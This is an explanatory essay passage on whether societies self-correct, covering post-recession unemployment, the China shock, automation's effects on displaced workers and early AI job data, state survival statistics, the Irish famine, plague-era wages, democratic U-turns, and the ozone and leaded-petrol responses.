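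The United States recovered much faster from the crash of 2008, with unemployment falling from 10% in 2009 to 3.5% ten years later. Danny Yagan used tax records to follow people who had lived in different places in 2007. For each extra percentage point that unemployment rose in their home area during the recession, they were more than 0.3 percentage points less likely to have a job in 2015, wherever they then lived. The unemployment rate in the harder-hit areas had largely recovered by 2015, but it excludes people who have stopped looking for work, as many of these people had.

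### South Africa since 1994

When apartheid ended in 1994, about one in five South African workers was unemployed. The official unemployment rate has stayed above 20% since 1997, and it peaked at 35.3% in late 2021. In the third quarter of 2025 it was 31.9%, or about eight million people. The rate was 42.4% if it includes people who want work but have given up looking.

The new government expected a rapid correction. Its 1996 economic plan, which cut the deficit and opened the economy to trade, forecast 6% growth and 400,000 new jobs a year by 2000. The economy grew less than half as fast as forecast, and formal employment outside farming shrank.

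According to the classical argument, when so many people are available, employers will hire more at lower wages or the unemployed will set up small businesses. Neither happened on a large enough scale. Apartheid's planners had put black townships far from offices and factories, so low-paid workers can spend a large share of their wages on commuting. Poor schools left many people without the skills that growing firms wanted. Unions and large companies agree on wages that the law then extends to small firms, and Jeremy Magruder estimated that these agreements cut employment in the industries they cover by 8% to 13%.

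In 2008, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues concluded that South Africa's high unemployment was mostly a new equilibrium rather than a temporary shock. The unemployment rate has since risen by about ten percentage points.

South Africa is the strongest case against the view that a society cannot carry on with mass unemployment. Its shops have customers, including many of the roughly 19 million people who receive social grants, and it has held free elections since 1994. In 2024 voters ended the African National Congress's majority, after it had governed for thirty years without fixing unemployment.

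### Chinese imports and American towns

After China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, its exports to the United States rose very quickly. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and others estimated that competition from Chinese imports eliminated between 2.0 and 2.4 million American jobs from 1999 to 2011. National unemployment was below 4% in 2019, which looks like a successful correction.

Economists had also expected individual towns to recover. Blanchard and Lawrence Katz found in 1992 that when an American state lost jobs, its unemployment rate returned to normal in about six years, mostly because people moved elsewhere. But when furniture factories in North Carolina and Tennessee closed, few of the workers moved away.

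In *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared US local labour markets by how much their industries competed with Chinese goods. Import competition had levelled off by about 2010, but in 2019 the most exposed places still had less manufacturing, a smaller share of adults in work and lower income per person than similar places that were less exposed.

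*Places versus People*, a 2025 follow-up with Maggie Jones and Bradley Setzler, tracked individual workers from 2000 to 2019. Total employment in the exposed places more than recovered after 2010, mostly through jobs in health care, education, shops and restaurants. These jobs paid relatively little and went mainly to people who had been children when the factories closed and to immigrants taking their first American job. Former factory workers took few of them. The share of adults in work stayed low. Most former factory workers did not stop working altogether, but they did not regain their old earnings, and they stayed where they were as they aged.

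So a town can end up with more jobs than before without replacing the jobs its factory workers lost. The correction came with the next generation, and someone laid off at 45 could benefit from it only through a son or daughter.

### Weavers and telephone operators

During Britain's industrial revolution, wages lagged behind output per worker for about sixty years. The economic historian Robert Allen calls this period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of Manchester's workers in the 1840s. Allen estimates that output per worker grew by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages grew by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker grew by 90% and real wages by 123%.

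| Period | Growth in output per worker | Growth in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

Allen explains the pause and its end by the same process. New machines were profitable but needed more capital than was available at first. Profits rose, the machines' owners invested a good part of them, and eventually there was enough capital per worker to push wages up. This negative feedback loop worked, but it took about sixty years. Gregory Clark, who uses different price and wage data, thinks wages started to climb earlier.

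The hand-loom weavers lived through most of the pause. Their pay had been falling since the early 1800s, yet about 240,000 cotton weavers still worked at hand looms in the 1820s. By 1850 about 43,000 remained, while the cotton mills employed some 330,000 people. Measured by total jobs, the industry had corrected itself, but mill owners mostly hired women and teenagers to mind power looms, so there was little work there for older weavers. Many kept weaving for less each year while their children went into the factories.

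Some economists think a new pause has begun. Lichtenberg reports that Allen told a *Financial Times* columnist in February 2026 that one began in the United States and Britain in the early 1970s. If so, it has lasted about fifty years.

Telephone exchanges allow a cleaner comparison because American cities mechanised them at different times. In the early twentieth century, operators connected calls by hand, and this was among the most common jobs for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switches serving more than half of the national network. *Answering the Call of Automation* (James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, 2024) compares cities before and after the change.

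Most operator jobs in a city disappeared soon after the change, but young women who came of age afterwards were just as likely to have a job as those before them, even though many of the changes came during the Depression. More of them became typists and secretaries or worked in restaurants and beauty parlours.

Feigenbaum and Gross then linked census records to trace the women who were operators when the machines arrived. Ten years later, these women were less likely to be working than comparable women elsewhere, and those who worked were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. The next group of eighteen-year-olds found other work with little trouble, but the displaced operators never fully recovered their losses.

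### Two centuries of mechanisation

The strongest evidence for correction comes from the very long run. The share of British workers on farms has fallen from more than a third in 1801 to about one in a hundred now, and machines have also taken over most spinning, weaving, digging, carrying and calculating. The population has grown sixfold over the same period, yet in early 2020 more than 76% of Britons aged 16 to 64 had a job, the highest share since comparable records began in 1971. Over a century and a half, wars and slumps have pushed British and American unemployment up and down, but neither rate has trended upward as mechanisation has advanced.

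New work replaced many of the lost jobs, as the reinstatement effect predicts. In a 2024 paper, Autor and three colleagues compared census job titles and found that about 60% of American workers in 2018 were in occupations that did not exist in 1940. The French Treasury (DG Trésor) states more generally in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that jobs created by past technological revolutions made up for those they destroyed. *The AI Layoff Trap* also calls past displacement "largely self-correcting", but cites Autor's finding that new work has not always kept pace with job losses in the last four decades.

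Part of the adjustment came from shorter working hours. A full-time American worker put in about 3,000 hours a year in 1870 and now works fewer than 2,000. If people still worked 1870 hours, the same amount of work would employ about a third fewer of them. Hours fell partly because richer workers chose more leisure, but unions and legislators also fought for shorter days, so market forces don't explain the whole reduction.

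The long record makes it very unlikely that machines which take over particular tasks will leave most people without work for good. It is weaker evidence about machines that could do nearly everything, because no one has yet tried them. The economist Wassily Leontief compared people with horses. Employment of horses in the United States rose for a century up to 1915. Railways and the telegraph had not reduced it, because goods still had to get to and from the station. Trucks and tractors then replaced most of the animals, and the number of horses and mules fell from about 26 million around the First World War to about three million by 1960.

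Unlike horses, people own property, vote, and buy things for one another, and some customers will pay extra for a human nurse or singer. These differences may well protect people, but the employment record of the last two centuries does not show that they will, so that case has to be argued separately.

### AI so far

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) ranked occupations by how much of their work a language model could do, then tracked employment to June 2026 using payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month. It found no sign of economy-wide job losses. Since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, employment in the sample had grown by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

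Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%. Older workers show no comparable gap.

Growth in other occupations made up for roughly two-thirds of the loss. The exposed occupations employed 57% of this age group in 2022, so their 11% fall removed about 6.3% of the group's jobs. Occupations employing the other 43% grew by 10%, which added back about 4.3%. Total employment at this age therefore fell by about 2%, while it grew in every older group. Some of the growth in other occupations might have happened without AI, so two-thirds is an upper limit on how much of the loss was corrected.

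The gap opened differently than in the older cases. Among the operators and factory workers, people already in the jobs lost most, while newcomers found other work. This time firms have mostly kept their staff and hired fewer beginners, and rates of leaving a job fell in both exposed and unexposed occupations. Base pay has barely responded, so there has been no sign so far of the adjustment classical economists relied on, in which wages fall and hiring revives. However, the data don't include bonuses and shares.

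This may be good news for most workers, since it spares them the kind of layoff that did lasting damage to the operators. It is less good for the kind of correction that eventually took place in the towns hit by Chinese imports, because that correction depended on young people finding jobs.

How much of the gap AI caused is uncertain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a gap of about 18 percentage points for young workers between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation halved it to about 9 points, and also controlling for interest rates and remote work left about 8, too small to rule out chance. Education could be a rival explanation, for example if the job market is poor for graduates in general, or AI could be affecting graduates more because models are best at what people learn from books. Some of the difference between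 the groups also predates ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. But the decline is steepest where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them, and the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

The pattern is similar in France. *Generative AI*, a Banque de France study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (October 2026), found that since late 2022 firms had cut permanent hiring of young people more in occupations that AI could most easily perform or assist. Fewer contracts also ended, and firms that reported heavy use of AI did not have significantly fewer employees in total than other firms. In press reports of the study, Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29, and Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) puts the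 fall in junior hiring for office jobs at 28%. Hiring was weak across the French economy in those years, and DG Trésor warns that firms sometimes blame AI for layoffs made for other reasons.

Canadian data are the best reason to doubt that AI is reducing employment. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, Statistics Canada, 2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, both in occupations exposed to AI and in others. It could not separate the effect of AI on recent changes from the effects of the pandemic's aftermath, population shifts and the trade dispute with the United States. MoneySense reported a further Statistics Canada study in November under the headline *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, according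 to Head Topics (*StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, November 2026).

Young Canadians are nonetheless struggling to find work. *The Weakest Link* attributes more than 89% of the recent rise in youth unemployment to weak hiring and finds that young people's chances of landing a job are close to the lowest in a generation. The Bank of Canada finds that unemployment risk has risen since 2019 in occupations highly exposed to AI, also because of slower hiring rather than more layoffs. A general hiring slump can look like an effect of AI because it hurts beginners first, and many beginners with degrees start in the office jobs that AI can do.

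None of these studies can yet show whether the job market is correcting itself. Total employment would be stable if AI had displaced few people, but also if it had displaced many who quickly found other work. Telling these apart requires following individuals, as researchers did with the operators. The payroll study instead compares age groups, so a worker who was 24 in 2022 has since left the group it tracks. The data also cover less than four years, compared with the forty that France needed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, say that they do not know whether the pattern will accelerate, stabilise or reverse.

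Past recessions suggest how earnings would normally recover for people starting work today. Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found that Canadian men who graduated in bad years at first earned about 9% less than those who graduated in better ones. The gap halved within five years and closed in about ten, largely because the men moved to better employers once hiring picked up. They recovered through junior jobs that came back when the recession ended. If people who started work in 2023 are following the same path, they should have made up about half of any loss by 2028.

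## Whether states and populations recover from crises

Unemployment statistics leave out the many states that did not last long enough to collect them. Famous ruins, such as those of Rome or the Maya cities, are also a biased sample, though people who doubt that societies correct themselves often cite them. Writers remember ruins and forget the bad decades that other societies survived. A fairer test includes many states and crises, whatever the outcome, and tracks the population separately from the state, since either can outlive the other.

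### How long states have lasted

In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), the Dutch ecologist Marten Scheffer and five colleagues collected the start and end dates of 324 states that existed between 2000 BC and AD 1800 and compared them with 291 cases from Seshat, a databank of past societies. They then used survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to study patients, to estimate how likely a state of a given age was to end in the next year.

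An earlier study of 42 empires found that an empire's risk of ending did not depend on its age. In the larger sample of states, the risk rose over the first two centuries and then levelled off. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) contrasts this with human ageing, in which the risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, so few people live past 100. Because the risk for states stopped rising, a few lasted far longer than usual.

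At least for a state's first 200 years, Scheffer's results don't fit the view that states become more durable with age. *Theories and Models* discusses Nassim Taleb's idea that each year a civilisation survives makes it likely to last longer still. Selection among states would have a similar effect if it left only the soundest standing.

The results don't explain why older states were more fragile. Scheffer suspects they recovered more slowly from shocks. Luke Kemp, one of his co-authors, describes supporting evidence in BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025). The Pueblo maize farmers of the American south-west went through crises in about 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, and just before each one their population took longer to recover from droughts. But Scheffer said in Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023) that such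 data do not exist for most premodern states. He also said that modern technology and trade may make today's states more stable.

The word "end" also covers very different events. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) counts Rome's change from republic to empire as an end, as well as cases in which a Chinese warlord seized the throne and governed much as before. In Mycenaean Greece, by contrast, the palaces burned and people stopped writing for about four centuries. Kemp hopes to separate such collapses from changes of ruler but has not yet done so. He left out 30 societies because experts dispute their dates or whether they were states. These include the Maya, the Indus Valley civilisation and Easter Island, so the sample omits some of the most famous collapses.

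States that failed quickly create a less obvious bias. Suppose 100 states form, and 20 fall apart within ten years and leave no records. A historian will know only of the other 80, none of which ended in its first decade, so young states will look safer than they were. Part of the rise in risk with age could come from this gap in the records. Both datasets share the problem, so their agreement does not rule it out.

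### What followed 168 crises

Seshat's researchers have also built a database of crises, meaning periods of unusual unrest and failing institutions, including some that could have become disasters but did not. In *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way*, Hoyer, Holder and colleagues (2025) analysed 168 crises from the database, from prehistory to the industrial age, and concluded that outcomes varied too much for there to be a "typical" crisis. The median crisis lasted 22 years, but some were over within a year and others lasted more than 200, according to a summary of an earlier version of the paper in *What factors allow societies to survive a crisis?* (FJehn, 2024).

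Peter Turchin, a member of the team, had published higher rates of violence from the first hundred or so cases, which Dissident Voice's *Ages in Turmoil* (2025) repeats. A single crisis can have several of these outcomes:

| Outcome | Share of crises | Cases counted |
|---|---|---|
| Revolution, civil war or both | 75% | About 100 |
| Population decline | 50% | About 100 |
| Major epidemic | 30% | About 100 |
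| Civil war | About 50% | 168 |
| Collapse | About 5% | 168 |
| Reform, where there was a revolution | 65% | 168 |
| Reform, where there was no revolution | 23% | 168 |

Only one crisis in twenty ended in collapse, which is good evidence that societies tend to survive. But half of the crises in Turchin's sample reduced the population, so survival often involved great suffering. Most crises brought no reform, and the worst were no more likely to bring it than the mild ones. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a problem gets solved once it becomes bad enough.

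The records behind these figures are patchy. Seshat's *Crisis Consequences* has 21 entries for each crisis, covering outcomes such as assassination and reforms such as a wider right to vote. For the fall of Tiwanaku, a state in the Andes that broke up around 1150, researchers marked 15 of the 21 as unknown, including every entry on reform. If unknown entries count as zero, societies that left fewer records will seem to have had milder crises and fewer reforms.

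Some societies did reform in time. *Crises Averted* (Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) examines four: the early Roman Republic, England in the early nineteenth century, Russia under Alexander II, and the United States around 1900. In 494 BC, ordinary Romans, many of them deep in debt to the rich, withdrew to a hill outside the city. Rome was almost constantly at war and needed them as soldiers and farmers. Over the next two centuries, its leading families forgave debts, abolished debt bondage, shared out land and gave the commoners' assembly the power to make laws.

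According to Complexity Science Hub's *When Collapse Wasn't Inevitable*, the four societies had leaders willing to give up some wealth and privilege, and governments able to carry out broad reforms. But all four had gained territory in the preceding decades, which gave them resources to share and somewhere to send people. Hoyer and his colleagues chose these cases because they had turned out well, so it is unclear how many societies had the same advantages and failed. The reforms did not always last. Rome's quarrels over land and debt returned in the 130s BC and led to a century of intermittent civil war. Russia freed its serfs in 1861 but still had revolutions in 1905 and 1917.

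### Falling returns to complexity

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the American archaeologist Joseph Tainter proposed a general reason why societies lose the ability to recover. He argued that societies solve problems by adding officials, soldiers, canals and laws. They tend to solve the easy problems first, so later additions cost as much as earlier ones and achieve less.

Suppose every 100 officials in a kingdom consume 1,000 tonnes of grain a year. The first hundred organise irrigation and add 5,000 tonnes to the harvest. The second hundred add 2,000, the third 1,000 and the fourth only 300. The fourth hundred therefore consume 700 tonnes a year more than they add, though the kingdom may have hired them for a good reason, such as guarding a new border. When a drought comes, the granary holds less than it would have a generation earlier. The king could dismiss some officials,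 but they would resist, and the border would still need guards.

Tainter thought the people of Rome ended up paying for a state that no longer gave them much in return. Early conquests brought in so much money that in 167 BC Rome stopped taxing its own citizens' land. Once the empire stopped growing, the emperors had to pay for the army out of taxes. By the late 260s AD they had cut the silver in their main coin from nearly 100% to less than 5%, and farmers were abandoning land to escape taxes. In Tainter's view, collapse can be a sensible way out for people in this position. It is a correction of a kind, since they no longer have to pay for the state.

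Tainter's theory is hard to test because nobody can measure the returns to an ancient bureaucracy. FJehn points out that crises were slightly more severe in the second half of a state's life, as the theory predicts, but the trend is weak. Tainter later described an exception, the Byzantine Empire, which lost its richest provinces in the seventh century, made its government and army much simpler, and survived for another 800 years.

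Whether collapse harms ordinary people is a separate dispute. Kemp points out that many premodern states were "grossly unequal and predatory", and that communities often survived a collapse and even prospered, an argument he develops in his book *Goliath's Curse*. *The People's History of Collapse* explains that earlier histories relied on records left by emperors and nobles, who had the most to lose. Skeletons provide some support for Kemp's view, since they show that Europeans grew taller in the two centuries after the western Roman Empire fell.

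In *The Fall of Rome* (2005), the historian Bryan Ward-Perkins replied to earlier versions of this view by showing that poor farmers lost good pottery and tiled roofs, and that even their cattle became smaller. The population also fell, so each survivor had more land, which may be why they ate better. The survivors' tall skeletons can't show whether the people who died would have accepted the trade.

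### Easter Island

Easter Island, or Rapa Nui, has long been the standard example of a society that destroyed itself. In *Collapse* (2005), the geographer Jared Diamond argued that the islanders cut down their palm forest, ruined their soil and descended into war and cannibalism. On this account, the population fell from perhaps 15,000 to a few thousand before Dutch ships arrived in 1722.

Víctor Moreno-Mayar and colleagues tested whether Easter Island's population crashed in the 1600s in *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas* (2024). They sequenced the DNA of 15 islanders who lived between about 1670 and 1950, according to ZME Science's *Legendary Easter Island navigators probably made return trips to South America*. After a population crashes, the descendants of the few survivors have unusually similar DNA. The researchers found no sign of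 a crash in the 1600s, and the population seems to have grown steadily from the thirteenth century until Europeans arrived. In a statement from the University of Copenhagen (2024), Moreno-Mayar said he believed the story of ecological suicide was "part of a colonial narrative".

The result is strong evidence against a collapse on the scale Diamond described. Fifteen genomes could still miss a smaller or briefer decline, because the method estimates how many people left descendants, not how many were alive. No one disputes that the forest disappeared. The forest never recovered, but the islanders coped with the loss by growing food in gardens covered with broken rock, which kept moisture in the soil.

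The catastrophe that struck the people of Rapa Nui (Easter Island) came from outside. In the 1860s Peruvian slave raiders carried off a third of them, according to Nature Asia. The few who were sent home brought smallpox. By 1877 only about 110 people were left.

### The Irish famine

Ireland's famine of 1845–1852 is much better documented, and the officials in charge expected markets to correct the shortage. In 1841 the island had 8.2 million people, about three million of whom lived mainly on potatoes because an acre or so could feed a family. Small farmers sold grain and pigs to pay the rent, and many labourers received a potato plot in place of wages. A new plant disease ruined a third or more of the crop in 1845 and more than three-quarters in 1846.

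Adam Smith argued that after a bad harvest, prices rise early, so people eat less and the food lasts longer, and merchants bring in grain from places where it is cheaper. He thought governments caused famines by interfering with this process. Charles Trevelyan, the Treasury official who ran relief during the Irish famine, agreed. He also thought Ireland would end up better off than before, with larger farms, paid labourers and less dependence on the potato. He called the famine "a direct stroke of an all-wise and all-merciful Providence".

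The first government to face the potato blight in Ireland was more willing to intervene in trade than its successor. In November 1845 the prime minister, Robert Peel, secretly ordered £100,000 worth of American maize. Officials sold it the following spring for about a penny a pound to keep prices down, and few people starved that season.

Peel lost office in June 1846. His successor, Lord John Russell, let grain exports continue and promised merchants that the government would not compete with them, except in the remote west. He relied on public works, which would pay people to build roads so that they could buy the food merchants brought in.

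Most of that food did not arrive until the next spring and summer. In 1846 Ireland still exported more grain than it imported, and by February 1847 the wholesale price of maize had reached about two pence a pound. A man who earned ten pence a day on the works could buy five pounds of it, or about 8,000 calories. That was roughly two-thirds of what a family of six needed, and it left nothing for rent or for days when snow stopped the work. More than 700,000 people were working on the roads in March 1847. Typhus and other fevers spread among people already starving.

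The mechanism Smith described did eventually work. Over 1847 as a whole, Ireland imported about six times as much grain as it exported, and the price of maize roughly halved between February and late summer. But the correction came about a year after the second crop failure, and a person without food dies in about two months. Historians disagree about how much an export ban would have helped, because exports could have replaced only a small part of the lost potatoes. Still, a ban that winter might have kept some people alive until the maize arrived.

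In early 1847 the British government gave up on public works in Ireland and opened soup kitchens. By July they were feeding three million people a day, more cheaply than the works had, and the death rate fell. The government closed them that autumn. The new potatoes were healthy, and officials treated the emergency as over. But hungry families had eaten their seed potatoes and planted little more than a tenth of the usual area, and the blight returned in 1848.

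From then on, Irish property owners had to pay for most of the relief through local taxes. Anyone who held more than a quarter of an acre had to give up the land to qualify for help. Landlords paid the tax on their poorest tenants' holdings, so they could save money by evicting them. Each eviction left more people in need of relief, which raised the tax and gave other landlords a reason to evict. Landlords evicted about a quarter of a million people between 1849 and 1854.

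About a million people died in Ireland's Great Famine and more than a million emigrated. The British government spent around £10 million on relief, much of it as loans, and about £70 million on the Crimean War a few years later. The census of 1851 counted 6.6 million people. Emigration continued for generations, and by the 1920s only 4.2 million people were left. In 2025 the island had about 7.4 million people, still fewer than in 1841, although it is now one of the richest places in Europe.

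The United Kingdom, which then included Ireland, came through all this intact, so counting only which states survived would reveal no crisis. Hoyer and his colleagues treat England as a success because its leaders averted revolution with reforms from the 1830s to 1867. The same Parliament governed Ireland in those years. Whether the system recovered therefore depends on whether one looks at the state, at England or at the Irish poor.

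### Wages after the Black Death

Labourers' wages in Ireland rose in the decades after the famine, partly because so many other workers had died or left. The Black Death of 1347–1351 had a similar effect on a much larger scale. It reduced England's population from about 4.8 million to 2.6 million in three years. The fields and ploughs remained, so there was nearly twice as much land for each worker, and landowners had to compete for people to farm it.

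Economists associate Thomas Malthus with a negative feedback loop between population and wages. Wages fall and more people die when there are many people for the available land, and wages rise when there are few. In England the rise in real wages after the plague took a generation to show, because in 1349 and 1351 the authorities ordered labourers to work for their pre-plague wages, and food prices also rose. Real wages clearly climbed from the 1370s, and by about 1450 a labourer's daily wage bought roughly twice as much as in the 1340s. The population then recovered, though it reached its old level only in the seventeenth century, and by 1600 workers had lost most of the gain.

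The loop depended on who held power, because a strong enough ruler could refuse to bargain with workers even when scarcity strengthened their position. FJehn, following Hoyer, points out that Egypt lost a similar share of its people, but its rulers responded with more repression and did not redistribute wealth. The historian Stuart Borsch found that Egyptian landholders demanded more from the surviving peasants while the irrigation system decayed, and that wages fell. In much of eastern Europe, landlords who were short of workers gradually tied them to the land as serfs.

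In *The Great Leveler* (2017), the historian Walter Scheidel argued that inequality tends to grow in peaceful, stable societies, and that nearly all the large reductions on record came through mass warfare, revolution, state collapse or plague. One of his examples is Japan, where the richest 1% received about 20% of all income in 1938 and about 6% in 1945. He acknowledged that most wars did not reduce inequality. If he is right, extreme inequality does eventually correct itself, but usually through events that are catastrophic for the people who live through them.

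Scheidel's critics think he underrates peaceful change. Sweden stayed out of both world wars, but the income share of its richest people fell about as much as elsewhere, over decades when unions grew, taxes rose and more children stayed in school. Scheidel answers that Sweden also armed itself and feared invasion. Daniel Waldenström argues in *Richer and More Equal* (2024) that wealth became less concentrated in the West mainly because ordinary people bought homes and saved for pensions, and much less because war destroyed large fortunes.

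Plague did not always reduce inequality. Guido Alfani found that inequality hardly changed in northern Italy after an epidemic killed about a third of the population in 1629–1630, apparently because rich families had learned from earlier plagues to use legal arrangements that kept their estates whole. Scheidel's pattern also comes mostly from centuries in which few people could vote, so it is weaker evidence about democracies.

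### Democratic decline and its reversal

Elections give a country a way to correct its government without violence. But a leader who gains control of the courts, the press and the electoral commission can stop elections from doing this. Public opinion then no longer corrects the government, however angry the public becomes.

Political scientists call a significant decline in a country's democracy autocratisation. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg tracks it with ratings from thousands of country experts. In *When Autocratization is Reversed*, Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of a turnaround, a decline closely followed by a new period of democratisation. They later called it a U-turn. In slides on the finished study, Nord (2025) counts 198 declines between 1900 and 2023, including those in countries that were already autocracies. Of these, 102 (52%)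 ended in a U-turn. About nine-tenths of the U-turns brought democracy back to its earlier level or higher.

The record is less encouraging for countries that began as democracies. In a V-Dem brief from January 2025, Marina Nord and Staffan Lindberg report 99 declines that began in democracies since 1900. In roughly 80% of them, the country became an autocracy. Only nine declines stopped before that point, as in Brazil in 2022 and Poland in 2023, when voters removed the government. Recovery usually came after democracy had broken down. In 46% of the declines, the country became an autocracy and then returned to democracy, on average within five years of the decline's start.

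In 28 countries the decline was still going on in 2023, and 13 of these had already become autocracies. That leaves roughly a fifth of the 99 cases, in which an autocracy took hold and lasted. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy that broke down had returned to its former level of democracy after a decline of more than ten years.

These rates depend on what counts as a decline. V-Dem includes only substantial declines, which makes breakdown look more likely once a decline begins. Kaufman (2025) points out that many more cases of backsliding never end in the loss of democracy, and that the outright collapse of democracies worldwide has been "far from catastrophic". More than half of all democracies have had no significant decline since 1994.

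It is also unclear how long recoveries last. *Can America recover from Trump?* (2025) describes a second team's study of U-turns, which looked at countries that had gone from democracy to autocracy and back since 1994. Nearly 90% failed to keep the level of democracy they had regained for even five years. This is compatible with V-Dem's seemingly opposite conclusion, because V-Dem measured whether countries regained their earlier level of democracy, while the second team measured whether they kept it.

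Judgments about whether a country has recovered can change quickly. Nord and Lindberg's brief listed the United States among the countries that had recently stopped a decline in time. By October 2025, *Can America recover from Trump?* was describing a president who had sent masked troops into opposition cities and was trying to jail his personal enemies.

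## Why some corrections came early, some late and some never

Crises of whole states usually have several causes, so it is hard to say when anyone could have known what was going wrong. This is easier to judge for harms with one main cause, because one can date the evidence and the response. The correction lag is the time between good evidence of a harm and action that ends it. People disagree about what counts as good evidence, so the table gives both the first serious warning and the year the evidence became hard to dismiss.

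| Harm | First serious warning | Strong evidence | Action | Lag from strong evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss | 1974 | 1985 | Treaty in 1987, ban in rich countries from 1996 | 2 years to the treaty, 11 to the ban |
| Leaded petrol | 1920s | 1979 | American ban in 1996, last sales anywhere in 2021 | 17 years in the United States, 42 worldwide |
| Newfoundland's northern cod | 1986 | 1989 | Fishery closed in 1992 | 3 years |
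| Climate change | 1979 | 1990 | Incomplete | More than 35 years so far |

### The ozone layer

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. When it thins, the risks of skin cancer, cataracts and crop damage rise, according to the United Nations' Ozone Secretariat. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift upwards, break apart and release chlorine that destroys ozone. They based this warning on chemistry, before anyone had measured a loss of ozone.

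The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making them if credible evidence showed they were harmful. It opposed further limits, and around 1980 it cut back its search for substitutes.

In May 1985 three British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. They could be sure because their colleagues had been measuring it there since 1957. In September 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production by the end of the century, before scientists had finished proving that CFCs caused the loss. When a panel led by NASA confirmed the link in March 1988, DuPont announced it would stop making CFCs. Later amendments to the protocol banned production.

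The United States pushed hardest for the treaty and also expected to gain far more from it than it would spend. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein notes that American officials expected it to cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. By their estimate, American cuts would have been worth making even if no other country had joined. DuPont had resumed its research on substitutes in 1986, and a worldwide limit would create customers for these products, which cost more than CFCs. But it opposed a complete ban until 1988, so its commercial interest probably made the correction easier but did not start it.

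Industry replaced CFCs with HCFCs, which also damage ozone, and then with HFCs, which don't damage it but are powerful greenhouse gases (International Ozone Commission, *World Ozone Day 2026*, 2026). Governments agreed in 2016 to cut HFCs too. These cuts should avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100.

Damage to the ozone layer will outlast the emissions that caused it by decades, because the chemicals stay in the air. In *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the World Meteorological Organization repeats the official 2022 forecast that, if policies hold, ozone should return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Even this unusually quick correction would therefore take over 90 years from the first warning to full repair.

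The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the trend. The 2025 hole was among the smallest in decades, according to WMO (2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the American ocean and weather agency, attributes the 2026 hole's size to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica. It reports that the hole could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger, an area bigger than India, if ozone-depleting chemicals had stayed at their 2000 peak.

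The correction also depends on continued monitoring. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC had risen. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again. After a meeting in November 2026, the Ozone Secretariat reported that governments had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. At that meeting governments agreed on $695 million to help poorer countries comply, but not on new monitoring stations for the regions that lack them. The treaty also exempts CFCs that factories use to make other chemicals, on the assumption that very little escapes. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that these leaks could delay recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years.

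### Leaded petrol

Thomas Midgley, the engineer who led the development of CFCs as a refrigerant, had earlier discovered that a lead compound stops engines from knocking. Petrol containing it went on sale in 1923, and DuPont, which also made CFCs, was a leading manufacturer of the compound. Both products became global pollutants, but leaded petrol took far longer to correct.

In October 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery died after breathing tetraethyl lead, a gasoline additive, and dozens more fell ill. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned in 1925 that slow poisoning from exhaust fumes was the greater danger, and that the fumes would be everywhere before the public noticed. Sales stopped for about a year while a government committee examined 252 drivers, garage hands and other workers. The committee found no good reason for a ban, but it warned that harm might take longer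 to show and urged the government to keep studying the question.

The government left the research to the industry. The makers of leaded petrol paid Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory produced most of it for about forty years. Kehoe argued that people had always absorbed lead and that it did no harm below 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood. American health officials now treat 3.5 as high for a child. As proof that lead in the body was natural, he pointed to Mexican villagers who had it despite living far from cars, but they ate from lead-glazed dishes.

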